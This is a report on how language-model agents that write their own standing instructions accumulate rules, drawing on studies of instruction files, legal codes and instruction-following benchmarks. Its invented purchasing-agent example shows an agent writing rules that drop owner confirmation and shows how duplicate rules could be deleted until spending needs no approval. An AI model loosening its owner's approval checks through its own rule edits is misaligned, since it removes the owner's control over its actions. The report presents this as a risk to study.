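# Preventing uncontrolled accumulation of instructions in agents that write their own rules

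## How agents come to write their own rules

A language-model agent is a computer program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks. The model is software trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Ordinary code lets the model run commands, edit files, search the web or send messages, and returns the results as text, which the model uses to choose its next step. Programmers use agents to write and repair code, and other people use them to sort email or place orders. An agent's owner is the person or organisation it acts for.

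Most agents work under standing rules, each of which is an instruction to follow in future tasks, such as "run the tests before saving a change". All the rules an agent works under, whoever wrote them, make up its rule set. At first people wrote these rules, but several agents now write some of them too, usually after a mistake or a correction. A rule set that the agent itself can add to is a self-extending rule set. People and agents tend to add rules faster than they remove them, as happens in statute books, and this creates three risks. The text can grow longer than its distinct requirements need (bloat), two rules can be impossible to follow at once (contradiction), and a rule can remain after everyone has forgotten why it exists (loss of original intent).

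### Why the rules have to be in writing

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Anything specific to the current job therefore has to be in the model's context window, the text it can take into account at one time. Each session of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, "begins with a fresh context window", according to the company's *How Claude remembers your project*. A developer who explains the team's file-naming rules on Monday would have to explain them again in a new session on Tuesday, unless someone had put them in a file that the software loads.

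Designers often tell the model directly that it won't remember earlier sessions. A default file for agents on OpenClaw, an open-source system, once contained the line "You wake up fresh each session", which *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) reproduces. In *Is this machine playing?* (2026), the agent gets a folder of text files to make up for this memory loss. One file records what happened, and another holds what the agent knows and can do. After each reset, the agent receives the second file in full but only a one-line summary of each past episode. It can still read the full record of episodes, but it has to think to open it.

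### The write loop

An agent that writes its own rules attempts a task, receives feedback, writes a rule, and works under that rule next time. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, ran this loop in a setting where every step is visible. The tasks came from IFEval, a set of prompts whose requirements a program can check, such as a fixed number of paragraphs. Chakrabarti hid the requirements and left only a vague objective ("draft a product announcement"). One model, the executor, did the task under the current rules. A program checked the output, and a second model, the maintainer, read the results and edited the rules for the next round.

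In one case the executor's text used the word "wilderness" twice, and the checker reported a failure in how often certain wording appeared. The maintainer concluded that the task called for five uses and wrote the rule "Use the word 'wilderness' exactly 5 times in your response". The rule was in the executor's context window from the next round on. The maintainer also recorded the failure and its guess at the remedy in a comment that later maintainers could read but the executor could not.

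The third step involves guesswork, and some of the guesses are poor. In another case, the checker complained repeatedly about the number of paragraphs. The rules already required two blank lines between paragraphs, and the maintainer raised the number to three, although the complaint had not mentioned blank lines. In a third case, a response broke off in mid-sentence. The maintainer's comment listed a length limit, conflicting instructions and an aborted output as possible causes, but the rule it added only required every sentence to be complete. These examples show how a tentative diagnosis becomes an unqualified command once it enters the file, but Chakrabarti picked them from 8,541 additions, so they do not give a rate of bad guesses.

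A rule can also come out too narrow. In *More Rules, Longer Lists?*, Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2026) told agents that certain flights belonged to "review queue B8" and gave Lufthansa as an example. Feedback then revealed that Thai Airways belonged to the queue and ITA Airways did not. The hidden rule covered the founding members of the airline group Star Alliance. Agents running on GPT-6-Luna, the weaker of the two models in the main comparison, mostly wrote down the corrected case. Across tasks of this kind, their notes included the newly revealed member 75 to 98% of the time but almost never named the group. On the stronger GPT-6-Sol, two of the methods solved 59 to 60% of the test inputs that depended on unseen members, up from 8%. Better models evidently write better rules from the same correction, at least when it points to a category the model can already recognize.

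Outside experiments, the feedback usually comes from a person, and the threshold for writing a rule varies by product. Anthropic advises users to add to their file when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, or when they find themselves typing a correction they typed last session. OpenClaw's agents are instructed to write after a single mistake. These agents, as Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains, run on a computer, talk to their owners through messaging apps such as WhatsApp, and stay active between conversations, with their own files and memory. The default file for each agent, OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, contains the lines "Learned a lesson: update AGENTS.md or the relevant skill" and "Made a mistake: document it so you do not repeat it", so the agent is designed to add to the file that governs it.

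The same template does provide for upkeep. The agent should record each of the owner's preferences in a separate file as a command beginning with a word like "Always" or "Never", along with a status and the date it observed the preference. When a preference changes, the agent should mark the old entry as superseded. Every few days, it should review its recent notes and remove what is out of date. But these instructions are only text that the model reads, so the upkeep depends on the model following them.

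### Where the rules live, and who can change them

The most common place for rules is the instruction file, a text file that the software loads when an agent starts work. Claude Code reads one named CLAUDE.md. Many other coding agents read AGENTS.md, a shared format that more than 60,000 open-source projects use, according to its website. The site's maintainers recommend treating the file as "living documentation". A large project can have many of these files, one for each part of the code, and the file nearest the code being edited takes precedence. OpenAI's main repository had 88 when the maintainers counted.

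People write most instruction files, but agents contribute to them too. A Claude Code command inspects the code and drafts a first CLAUDE.md, and a user can tell the agent to add a line at any time. After several people or agents have edited a file, it can be hard to tell which rules the agent wrote. This matters when using data from real projects, which mostly describes sets of instructions that people and agents maintain together. A company can also install a CLAUDE.md for everyone on a machine, and individual users cannot switch it off.

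A memory note is text that an agent saves for its own later use. In the experiments of *The Memory Trap* (2026), the agent's instructions include a reminder to "keep a note about this user in your MEMORY.md file", and in a later session the note appears as a message before the new task. GitHub's Copilot Memory and Claude Code's auto memory are features of this kind. Auto memory is on by default, and Claude decides what to save. The first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of its MEMORY.md, whichever is less, load at the start of every conversation. Claude keeps longer notes in separate files and opens them when it needs them. The owner can read, edit or delete any of these notes. Some notes are facts ("the API tests require a local Redis instance") and others are rules ("always use pnpm, not npm"), but both reach the model in the same way.

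Claude Code users once pressed the # key to write something into CLAUDE.md. With auto memory, Claude now saves relevant memories automatically, according to Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026). This spares people work, but a user who pressed the key had chosen the entry and knew it was there, while a user of auto memory has to open the folder to find out what was saved. It is unclear how many do. For *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 developers who use coding agents across several projects. Eleven said that as files such as CLAUDE.md grew, they rarely read them in full and could not confirm which rules the agent was following. The sample is small, but people and agents edit these files together, so one would expect people to know them better than notes an agent keeps for itself.

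Longer procedures often go into skills, which an agent loads only when a task calls for them. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* describes a skill as a folder with a main file, SKILL.md. At startup the agent sees only each skill's name and description. If a skill for filling in PDF forms looks relevant, the agent reads the main file and can then open other files in the folder. People write skills, often by asking the agent to record what worked and what went wrong. Anthropic said it hoped agents would eventually create, edit and evaluate skills on their own, and OpenClaw's template already has its agents update them.

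Research systems also use a curated playbook, a list of short entries that software revises after each task without needing a person's approval. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system. Its forerunner, Dynamic Cheatsheet, rewrites the whole text each time. In all six methods that Qiu and colleagues tested, a model reflects on failures before writing. Four of the methods edit the stored text piece by piece, while the other two rewrite it. Only three require an update to meet some condition before keeping it.

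### A system that enforces its own rules

In all these forms the rule is text, and the model might not follow it. Anthropic calls such files "context, not enforced configuration" and recommends a script that runs at fixed moments for anything that must happen every time. *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (Yu, Liang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which agents write rules and scripts then enforce them.

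The system, SATLUTION, improves programs for Boolean satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. One agent plans a change, a second writes the code, and a cluster of computers measures the result. Yu and colleagues wrote the first rules themselves. These rules cover the goal, some basic knowledge of the field, the required file structure, and strict tests of correctness, including a ban on guessing an answer without proof.

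The rules then change along with the program. After each cycle, an analyser reviews the compiler errors, wrong answers, missing documents and new kinds of failure, and proposes patches to the rules. An updater inserts each patch as a specific edit and saves a numbered snapshot of the whole set. A patch might append a block under the heading "FORBIDDEN", with a sample of the offending code and the reason for the rule. The agents keep six rule files, which cover compliance checks, testing before evaluation, correctness, record-keeping, forbidden patterns and how the rules themselves evolve. Before a new version of the program reaches the evaluator, scripts scan it for forbidden patterns and missing documents. Every patch that Yu and colleagues give as an example adds or tightens a rule.

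The best three of the resulting programs solved 347, 345 and 344 problems from the 2025 SAT Competition, the field's annual contest, in Yu and colleagues' own runs, while the gold and silver medallists solved 334 and 331. It is harder to tell how much the self-written rules contributed. In an early trial of 20 cycles without the human-written rules, 7 cycles failed and 8 produced markedly worse programs. Over the 70 cycles of the main run, only 9 versions were markedly worse, though 11 crashed on some problems and 4 failed the correctness checks. This comparison suggests that the human-written rules helped, but the evidence is rough because the trial came first and the system was still changing. Yu and colleagues report that agents relying on self-written rules alone "consistently underperformed" and made unstable changes. The self-written rules seem to have worked as additions to a fixed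 base of human-written ones.

### Four terms from law

Legislatures have dealt with growing rule sets for much longer than agents have, and this report uses four of their terms. A statute is a law that a legislature has enacted. A regulation is a rule that a government department or agency issues, generally under the authority of a statute, and it also has the force of law. Both definitions follow the *Glossary of Statutory, Legislative and Regulatory Terms* of the US National Human Genome Research Institute.

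A law that falls out of use normally remains in force until it is formally repealed, so somebody has to look for outdated provisions. In the United States, that duty falls partly on the House of Representatives' Office of the Law Revision Counsel, which must recommend "the repeal of obsolete, superfluous, and superseded provisions" (*2 U.S.C. § 285b*, 2023).

Codification arranges laws by subject and works later amendments into the text, whereas the yearly volumes print laws in the order they were enacted. The first United States Code, from 1926, fitted into one volume, and the present one fills many. *Positive Law Codification*, from the Office of the Law Revision Counsel, describes a stricter form, in which Congress enacts a restated title as a single new law and repeals the old enactments it replaces. The new law should keep the old meaning even though the wording changes, so codification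 can drop duplicates and expired clauses but cannot drop a provision just because it is bad.

### An example: the purchasing agent

In this invented example, a small company uses an agent to order supplies, and the agent loads all six rules below at the start of every session. The rule file contains only each rule's number, date and text; the other two columns are for the reader.

| Rule | Date | Text | Written by | Occasion |
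|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 12 January 2026 | Ask before any purchase above $500. | Owner | Set by choice |
| R2 | 9 February 2026 | Do not order from supplier K. | Agent | A late delivery |
| R3 | 2 March 2026 | Always take the cheapest quote. | Agent | None noted |
| R4 | 18 May 2026 | Order printer supplies from supplier K. | Agent | A shortage |
| R5 | 6 July 2026 | Do not ask for confirmation on reorders. | Agent | One remark about paper |
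| R6 | 14 September 2026 | Never give suppliers the customer list. | Owner | Set by choice |

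## Accumulation: why rules are added faster than they are removed

Rules accumulate when more are added than removed. The purchasing agent and its owner added six rules in eight months and removed none. When the agent had a reason to order from supplier K again, it wrote R4 and left R2 in place.

A rule set can grow for good reasons. R6 protects the customer list, which no earlier rule did, and a company that gives its agent new duties should expect a longer file. Growth is a problem when the set would keep getting longer even if the agent's work stayed the same, because nobody removes rules that are no longer useful. Most of the data researchers have are rule counts, which can't distinguish useful growth from surplus.

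### Growth in real instruction files

The most detailed field data come from Chakrabarti, who tracked individual rules through the history of instruction files in 1,867 public repositories, which store a project's files and a record of every change. The repositories came from *Agent READMEs* (2025), an earlier survey that described such files as evolving configuration rather than static text. Chakrabarti's software split each file into individual rules and matched them from one version to the next, allowing for small changes in wording. A rule with no match in the next version counted as removed, and this method produced 247,694 rule lifetimes. In a hand-checked sample, every match was correct, and the software found 93% of the true matches.

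On average, the number of rules in a file rose by 226% over the file's life, while the rules themselves became only about 5% longer. A minority of files that grew enormously account for much of that average. The median file grew by about 19%, or by 35% if one stops counting at a file's first large cut. Of the repositories with more than one version on record, 64.3% gained rules and 26.6% lost them. At the last recorded version, the median file held 39 rules, and one file in ten held 131 or more. Chakrabarti writes that these files "grow without bound", which fits the longest files better than the typical one.

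People and agents removed most rules in bulk rather than one at a time. Chakrabarti defines a rewrite as a commit that removes at least three quarters of the rules in a file with five or more, and 67.2% of all rule removals happened in rewrites. The median rewrite removed 52 rules and added 12, and almost a third of rewrites emptied the file. The reasons are mostly unknown. Only 5% of the commit messages for these rewrites mentioned that the file had grown too long or needed trimming, and none mentioned that the file had stopped working.

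Files started growing again after they were rewritten. Chakrabarti compared 52 files before and after their first rewrite, each with at least ten commits on either side. The median file had been growing by 2.8% per commit, the rewrite cut it by 73.1%, and afterwards it grew by 4.8% per commit. This is weak evidence that rewrites speed up growth, because the faster rate comes from only 52 files, disappears under one of the three definitions of a rewrite that Chakrabarti tried, and is a percentage of a much smaller file. Measured against its size just before the rewrite, the median file gained about 21 percentage points in the ten commits before the cut and about 12 in the ten commits after.

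Some of the growth after a rewrite comes from restoring rules that the rewrite removed. Of the rules that were added back to a file, 60% had been removed in a rewrite, and some of those were probably still needed.

### A model of why rules stay

Adding a rule slightly burdens every later task with one more line of text, whereas deleting a rule can bring back an old failure, which does its harm all at once. Chakrabarti models this imbalance. In the model, a careful maintainer, whether a person or an agent, deletes a rule only if its rationale is still recoverable (the failure or request behind it and what it was expected to fix) and the rule is surplus, meaning the agent does no worse without it.

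The deletion hazard is the chance that a maintainer deletes a surviving rule at the next revision. In the model it is the product of the chances of those two conditions:

h(a) = ρ(a) × s(a)

Here a is the rule's age in commits, ρ(a) is the chance that the rationale can still be recovered at that age, and s(a) is the chance that the rule is surplus.

If ρ loses the same fraction at every commit, then ρ(a) = e^(−ba). Chakrabarti estimates b at 0.222, so about 80% of the recoverable rationales survive each commit, and half are gone after ln 2 / 0.222 = 3.1 commits. With s estimated at 0.072, a rule has a 5.8% chance of deletion when it is one commit old, 0.8% at ten commits, and less than 0.1% at twenty.

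A rule stays in the file only if it survives every commit, so its chance of reaching a given age is the product of (1 − h) over the commits up to that age, where h is the hazard, or chance of deletion, at each commit. With a constant hazard, this product would shrink towards zero and every rule would eventually be deleted. With geometric decay, the hazards add up to only about 0.29 over an unlimited future and the product levels off at 0.745, so 74.5% of rules are never deleted. A rule that lasts twelve commits has about a 98% chance of lasting for ever.

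If a team adds five rules per commit, it has added 500 after 100 commits, and about 370 of those will never be deleted. The file also holds a few recent rules that will be. In the long run, each commit removes only about 1.3 rules, so the set grows by about 3.7 rules per commit even though the work stays the same.

By comparison, if every rule had a constant 3% chance of removal per commit, removals would rise with the number of rules until they matched additions at about 167 rules (5 / 0.03). Chakrabarti's data give roughly this 3% rate if one assumes that a rule's age doesn't affect its chance of removal.

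| Commits | Rules in the file if rationales are forgotten | Rules in the file with a steady 3% hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43 | 44 |
| 50 | 192 | 130 |
| 100 | 378 | 159 |
| 200 | 751 | 166 |

After ten commits the two columns are almost the same. The forecast of endless growth therefore depends on what happens to old rules, for which the evidence is thinner. Chakrabarti's plot of the decay stops at four half-lives, or about twelve commits for an average repository. Of the five curves that Chakrabarti fitted, the geometric one fits best, explaining 82% of the variation against 29% for the runner-up. But under the runner-up, where the hazard falls more slowly, every rule is eventually deleted. The decay rate also varies widely between repositories. "For good" means only that nobody deletes the rule individually, because the model leaves out the rewrites that cause most removals.

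### The cost of checking every rule

A maintainer who has lost a rule's rationale could still run a removal test by deleting the rule and comparing the agent's results on some tasks with and without it. But this test can miss a needed rule if another rule covers the same cases. Suppose the purchasing agent adds a seventh rule, "Get the owner's approval for any order over $500", which repeats R1. Deleting either rule alone changes nothing, because the other still covers large orders. A maintainer who trusts both results and deletes both rules leaves the agent able to spend any amount without asking.

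To be sure of finding the smallest set of rules that works equally well, the maintainer would have to test combinations of rules. A set of n rules has 2^n subsets, which is 128 for seven rules and about 550 billion for the 39 rules in the median file. Each test also needs several runs, because a model sometimes breaks a rule it was given and sometimes meets a requirement that no rule mentions. If the reason for a rule is recorded, the maintainer can skip this search, remove the rule, and check whether the original failure comes back.

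Exponentially many tests are needed only to guarantee the smallest possible set of rules. A maintainer could instead delete R1 and then test the seventh rule against the shortened file, where removing it would cause a failure. Working through a file this way takes about one test per rule. The result may not be the smallest possible set, but this method avoids deleting rules that the shortened file still needs. Chakrabarti's argument therefore explains why nobody finds the minimum, but it is a less convincing explanation of why people hardly prune at all.

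### Other explanations for the falling hazard

Chakrabarti's central finding in the field data is that a rule's hazard of deletion falls with age, both across files and within single files. Forgetting is one of several possible causes. If rules were deleted mainly because requirements go stale, the hazard would rise with age, since old rules would be the most likely to be out of date and maintainers who noticed would delete them more often than new ones. Requirements may still go stale, but if they do, people aren't removing old rules at a matching rate.

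The diluted-effort explanation has more support. If maintainers spend a fixed amount of time on upkeep, each rule gets less attention as the file grows, and the total number of deletions stays flat. In the data, a file with twice as many rules had about 1.7 times as many deletions, so attention per rule does drop somewhat. But the deletion hazard still falls with a rule's age after Chakrabarti controls for file size, so dilution can't fully explain the pattern.

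The alternative explanation that is hardest to dismiss is that some rules are more fragile than others. Bad rules are removed early and sound ones remain, so the average hazard of removal falls even if nobody forgets anything. Chakrabarti tested a model in which fragility varies smoothly from rule to rule, and it fitted worse than a constant hazard. Allowing some files within a repository to be more fragile than others explained only 4.8% of the decline in hazard.

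A simpler version also passes these tests. Suppose a quarter of new rules are mistakes, each with a one-in-five chance of deletion at every commit, and the rest are sound and never deleted. The hazard then falls almost geometrically, which gives nearly the same curve as the forgetting model, but here the old rules remain because the agent needs them. Chakrabarti fitted five curves but did not include this two-group mixture.

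Chakrabarti also found that a rule's author deletes it 1.33 times as often as other people do. This may be because authors are more likely to remember why they added the rule, but they are also the people most likely to correct their own mistakes. Chakrabarti's experiments give better evidence that rules accumulate because the reasons for them are lost. The tasks never changed and agents did all the maintenance, yet rule sets still ended at about three times the size of a reference set. Recording the reasons removed nearly all of the excess. The reference sets had only two or three rules each, so the experiments show that lost reasons can cause surplus growth, but not how much of the growth in real files is surplus.

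The field data are also correlational, and they describe files that people and agents maintain together. *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a census of instruction files, found that 26.2% of ordinary commits to CLAUDE.md in one group of repositories carried a mark of AI authorship. The true share may be higher, since a person can commit an agent's text without any mark. Chakrabarti doesn't estimate separate hazards for rules written by people and rules written by agents, so the 74.5% may not hold for a set that an agent maintains alone. An agent that begins each session with an empty context window might lose the reasons for its rules faster than a person does, but it might also delete rules more readily. In the experiments, agents without recorded reasons made unprompted wholesale rewrites about 0.4 times per run of 51 rounds, usually after a period of growth.

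### Written rules in organisations

Sociologists studied the same process in universities and companies long before agents existed, and Chakrabarti borrowed the form of the hazard equation from them. Zhou's *The Dynamics of Organizational Rules* (1993), as Chakrabarti summarises it, treats change in a rule as a random process whose rate depends on the rule's age. For *The Dynamics of Rules* (2000), March, Schulz and Zhou coded rules from Stanford University's archive, including those on student conduct, faculty appointments, accounting and purchasing. In their account, changing one part of a rule system leads to adjustments in others, and people's attention to rule-making rises, runs out and moves elsewhere. So even a university with permanent staff doesn't review its rules at a steady rate.

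Chakrabarti's model assumes that additions continue at the same pace however long the file becomes. But Schulz (1998) found in the records of a large American research university that new rules appeared more slowly as the number of existing rules grew. Schulz's explanation is that an organisation with more rules handles more situations by routine, so it meets fewer new ones, learns less, and has less reason to write another rule. If agents worked like this, growth would slow even with no deletions, because each good rule would prevent the failure that might have prompted the next one.

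Instruction files show little sign of it so far. In Chakrabarti's data, files with twice as many rules received about 10% more additions, though busy projects may have both longer files and more edits. As Schulz would expect, the share of additions unlike anything the file had held before fell by 5.9 percentage points each time a file's version count doubled, so maintainers seem to keep adding instructions even as they run short of new ones.

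*Do Rules Breed Rules?* (2016) used archives and interviews to trace how national and supranational rules led to further internal rules at Gasunie, a Dutch gas company. This is compatible with Schulz, who measured how the number of rules a university already had affected the creation of new ones. An organisation can write fewer rules as its own stock grows and still need several more when a new law arrives. Similarly, a project's instruction file could gain fewer rules as it grows and still need more when the company changes the instruction file it installs on every machine.

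Long-lived rule sets can also shrink. In *Weber and legal rule evolution*, Jennings, Schultz and colleagues (2005) examined every section of a regional water law over 90 years. Both the number of sections and the amount of text fell, although the researchers had expected steady growth. Slow expansions were followed by rapid collapses. Instruction files grow and are rewritten in a similar pattern, but in the water law the collapses outweighed the growth. Most of the expansion came from revisions to existing sections, which a count of new rules would miss. Court interpretations, changes in political parties and shocks such as war drove the expansion.

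### The growth of statutes and regulations

National law has mostly grown. Katz, Coupette and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Societies and the Growth of the Law*, compared American and German federal statutes in 1994 and 2018. The American text grew from 14.0 to 21.2 million words (51%) and the German text from 4.5 to 7.4 million (64%), roughly 2% a year in both countries. Both legal systems were already fully developed in 1994.

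Much of this growth seems to come from new rules for new tasks. Katz and colleagues grouped the laws by subject and found that social welfare and financial regulation grew fastest, while tax, environmental and immigration law also grew strongly. They conclude that the main cause was the expansion of the welfare state and of the taxes that pay for it. Some subjects shrank, including German law on war restitution, as one would expect when a need passes. In *A Century of Evolution in the Complexity of the United States Legal Code*, Jeong, Holehouse and colleagues (2025) found that the US Code has grown steadily since its early editions. Since 1994, most of its titles (its main subject divisions) have expanded mainly by becoming broader, which also suggests new subject matter, but none of these findings establish that the older provisions are still needed.

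The number of German federal acts rose from about 1,550 in 1994 to over 1,800 in 2005. The government then deliberately cut it to around 1,550 by 2011, but it had risen to about 1,600 by 2018. The total text still grew by 64% between 1994 and 2018, so fewer acts did not mean less law. *Measuring Law Over Time* (2021), which counts structural units such as sections and paragraphs, reports only a small drop between 2005 and 2010. By 2019, German statutes had about 30% more of these units than in 1998.

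Researchers measure American regulation by counting restrictions, which are words and phrases such as "shall", "must" and "may not" in the Code of Federal Regulations. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) puts the total at about 400,000 in 1970 and 1.1 million in 2024, an average increase of 1.9% a year. An earlier series, in McLaughlin (2013), *Testimony on the Human Costs of the US Regulatory System*, rises every year from 834,649 in 1997 to 1,001,153 in 2010. McLaughlin's explanation, which is close to Chakrabarti's account of instruction files, is that politicians respond to a crisis by creating new regulations and the system has no built-in way to remove old ones.

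Both documents argue for deregulation, but their counts don't suggest that growth is accelerating. Combined, the counts imply growth of nearly 3% a year before 1997, about 1.4% from 1997 to 2010, and less than 1% since. The comparison is rough because the counting method may have changed between the two series. A count of restrictions also gives a ban on one chemical the same weight as a ban on a whole industry.

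After the first year of the second Trump administration, the Code of Federal Regulations had 9,751 fewer restrictions, a drop of 0.87%, and 0.57% fewer words, according to McLaughlin (2026) in *Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?* But its page count rose 1.3%, to 190,627, according to Crews (2026) in *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*. The administration had ordered agencies to remove ten rules for each new one, and it reported 646 deregulatory actions against 5 significant new regulations in the first eight months of the fiscal year. Only 218 of the 646 changed the code. The deregulation came mainly from issuing fewer new rules, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Behind the $211.8 Billion*. In January, the Federal Reserve (2026) published a forecast that 30% of restrictions would be gone by 2030. At the pace McLaughlin measured, about 4% would be gone after five years.

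## Bloat: what a long rule set costs

A rule set is bloated if it has more text than its distinct requirements need. A requirement is distinct if dropping it would change what the agent ought to do in some situation. The purchasing agent's R1 is a distinct requirement, but the seventh rule imagined earlier only repeats it, so even a file of seven rules can be bloated. A hospital's agent might need 300 rules about doses and allergies, and if each covers a case that no other rule covers, the file is long but not bloated.

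A line count alone therefore can't measure bloat. Researchers also have to know what the owner wants. Chakrabarti knew this only because the experiments used tasks with a fixed list of hidden requirements. For real files, researchers either judge each passage or fall back on length.

Under this definition, even the recorded reason for a rule counts as surplus if the agent has to read it before every task, because it adds no requirement. Comments hidden from the working agent, like those in Chakrabarti's experiments, avoid this problem.

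### What the surplus consists of

*Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files* (dos Santos, Costa and colleagues, 2026) has the best catalogue of surplus in real instruction files, which people and agents maintain together. The researchers used 14 articles of advice on such files to list six common mistakes, which they call "smells", programmers' slang for signs of poor design. They then checked the files of 100 very popular open-source projects and found at least one smell in 91 of them.

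That figure is weaker evidence of bloat than it seems. The smell named "Context Bloat" covers any file of 200 lines or more, so the 42 files with that smell are long but not necessarily bloated. Another smell covers the 24 files that nobody had changed since the first commit. A language model searched for the other four smells, and one of the researchers then rejected 24 of its 141 findings. The published total of 207 smells still includes those 24 rejected findings, so the 91 may also be slightly too high.

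The confirmed findings include 58 files with rules that repeated what a linter or formatter (a program that checks or corrects the style of code) already enforced. The file for Google's adk-python project, for example, specified two-space indentation and lines of at most 80 characters. In 29 files, instructions for rare jobs, such as adding an operating system to quickemu (a tool for running virtual machines), loaded in every session. The agent needs those instructions occasionally, so the remedy is to move them into a skill, as adk-python's maintainers later did with their style guide. Some text had little to do with the agent's work. The 1,477-line file for javascript-obfuscator, for example, included 22 lines listing the product's features.

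These smells come from practitioners' advice, and dos Santos and colleagues didn't test whether removing them improves an agent's work. A rule that repeats what a linter enforces might still save the agent from failing the check and having to try again.

Agents that write their own rules also accumulate surplus text when they list corrected cases instead of writing one general rule, as in the airline example. Qiu and colleagues designed the CLR-Bench benchmark to expose this habit. It adds a hidden rule at each of four levels while the earlier rules stay in force, so an agent that keeps lists needs another list at every level. With GPT-6-Luna, 91% of the notes from two leading methods contained only the cases already seen, or nothing on the subject. Only 6% named the category or listed its members, compared with 58% for the stronger GPT-6-Sol.

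The lists also worked badly. The agent's programs applied the rule to 89% of the members that had never come up in feedback when the notes named the category or listed its members, but to only 9% when the notes held just the cases already seen. Revealing another member didn't help much. ACE, the playbook method from *Agentic Context Engineering*, handled the newly revealed member correctly 93.5% of the time and a still-unseen one 9.5%, so it had only lengthened the list.

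The practice tasks were part of the problem, because an agent could pass them with a list. With GPT-6-Luna, ACE passed 95% of the practice levels, but its programs missed most of the unseen members in the tests. An owner who corrects only the mistakes that turn up gives an agent a similar incentive to write lists.

Guessing the category can also go wrong. On GPT-6-Sol, a method called EvoSkill applied the rules to 41% of the unseen members, but also to 47% of the similar items that should have been left alone. If the purchasing agent had replaced R2 with "Avoid suppliers that deliver late", it might have dropped a supplier the owner wanted to keep. A longer list at least limits such mistakes to cases somebody has checked.

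### Following many rules at once

The usual argument against long rule sets is that models start to ignore some of the rules. The best-known evidence is IFScale, a test that Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) introduced in *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* A model has to write a business report that includes every word on a list of up to 500, and each word counts as one instruction. The best of the 20 models tested included 68% of the words when the list had 500.

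In its review of this research, *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) reports that models declined in different ways. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a certain number of words and then deteriorated quickly. GPT-4.1 declined steadily, while GPT-4o declined fastest early on. With 150 to 200 words, models missed later entries noticeably more often than earlier ones.

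Those results are now out of date. Arize's *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* describes a May 2026 rerun that first reproduced the old curves on three of the original models. The newer models handled 500 words so easily that the test needed a vocabulary of 10,000. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the words on lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half at 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro missed nearly half at 2,000. Arize puts the typical limit at about 2,000 words, up from 200 to 300 a year earlier. Arize sells software for monitoring agents, but the code and data are public and the improvement is far too large to be noise.

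A test from July 2026 seems to contradict this. In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) gave five models 10 to 160 rules for writing a short essay. Five rules covered things such as the word count, opening word and closing sentence, and the rest required or banned particular words. By 80 rules, almost no essay from any model satisfied all of them.

Much of the disagreement comes from the scoring. Arize reports the share of rules a model follows, whereas Eliav counts only perfect essays. A model that includes 99% of 5,000 words has missed 50, which Eliav's measure would count as a failure. If a model follows each of n rules with the same chance p, and the failures are independent, its chance of following all of them is p^n. One can therefore work backwards from Eliav's results for Claude Sonnet 5:

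| Rules | Essays that followed every rule | Implied chance of following each rule |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93.8% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 75.0% | 98.6% |
| 40 | 23.8% | 96.5% |
| 80 | 0% | n/a |

Compounding explains much of the fall, but not all of it. If Sonnet 5 had followed each rule as reliably as it did when given ten, it would have followed all 80 in about 60% of its essays, but it did so in none of 160 attempts. So the chance of following each rule fell as well. The task may also have become harder, since the model had to fit dozens of required words into an essay of limited length.

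The independence assumption is only a rough guide. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models with up to 12 constraints of 36 types. At eight constraints, a model that met about 41% of the individual constraints met all eight 5.7% of the time. If failures were independent, that figure would have been below 0.1%, so the failures must cluster in some answers. Once there were seven constraints, even the strongest model met all of them less than half the time. This limit is much lower than the one Eliav found.

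The kind of rule evidently matters as much as the number. Kutomanov argues that the instructions in most of the field's tests differ in nature and difficulty, so adding more of them also changes the task. In *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, for example, Anand and Chattaraj (2026) drew up to 20 instructions at random from a pool of 22. As the number rose from one to 20, the share that models followed fell from about 96% to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. But 15 of the 231 possible pairs were contradictory, such as a 50-word limit and a 150-word minimum. A random set of 20 contains about 12 of those pairs on average, so no model could have scored 100%. Contradictions therefore caused some of the decline, and a shorter file with the same contradictions would not avoid it.

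Another limitation of all these tests is that every rule applies to every answer, whereas most standing rules apply only occasionally. The purchasing agent can ignore R4 unless it is buying printer supplies. An agent with 80 rules might have to follow five on a given task, but it still has to work out which five.

### Instruction files in real projects

McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested length under more realistic conditions. In 1,650 sessions, Claude Code worked on real programming tasks, usually with an instruction file that told it to begin every new or changed function with the comment "// @tracked". McMillan varied the file's length by adding material typical of real instruction files. The agent never wrote the comment without the file, so any compliance came from the rule.

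The file's length made no detectable difference to how often the agent followed the rule. It complied in 60.0% of functions with a 25-line file, 65.2% with 100 lines, 67.7% with 250 and 64.0% with 500. A Bayesian comparison favoured "no effect" by about ten to one. Moving the rule within the file, splitting the material across several files and adding a contradictory rule also made no detectable difference, though the evidence on position and splitting is weaker. The task mattered far more. Compliance was 71% when the agent built an analytics page and 45% when it reworked a sidebar. Compliance also tended to fall during a session, with its odds dropping by about 5.6% for each further function the agent wrote.

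This is good evidence that a few hundred extra lines don't make an agent ignore a simple rule. It is weaker evidence about bloat in general, because McMillan scored only that one rule. An agent could have kept writing the comment while neglecting the other conventions in the file. The experiment also had only a 70% chance of detecting a ten-point effect of length, so it could easily have missed a smaller one.

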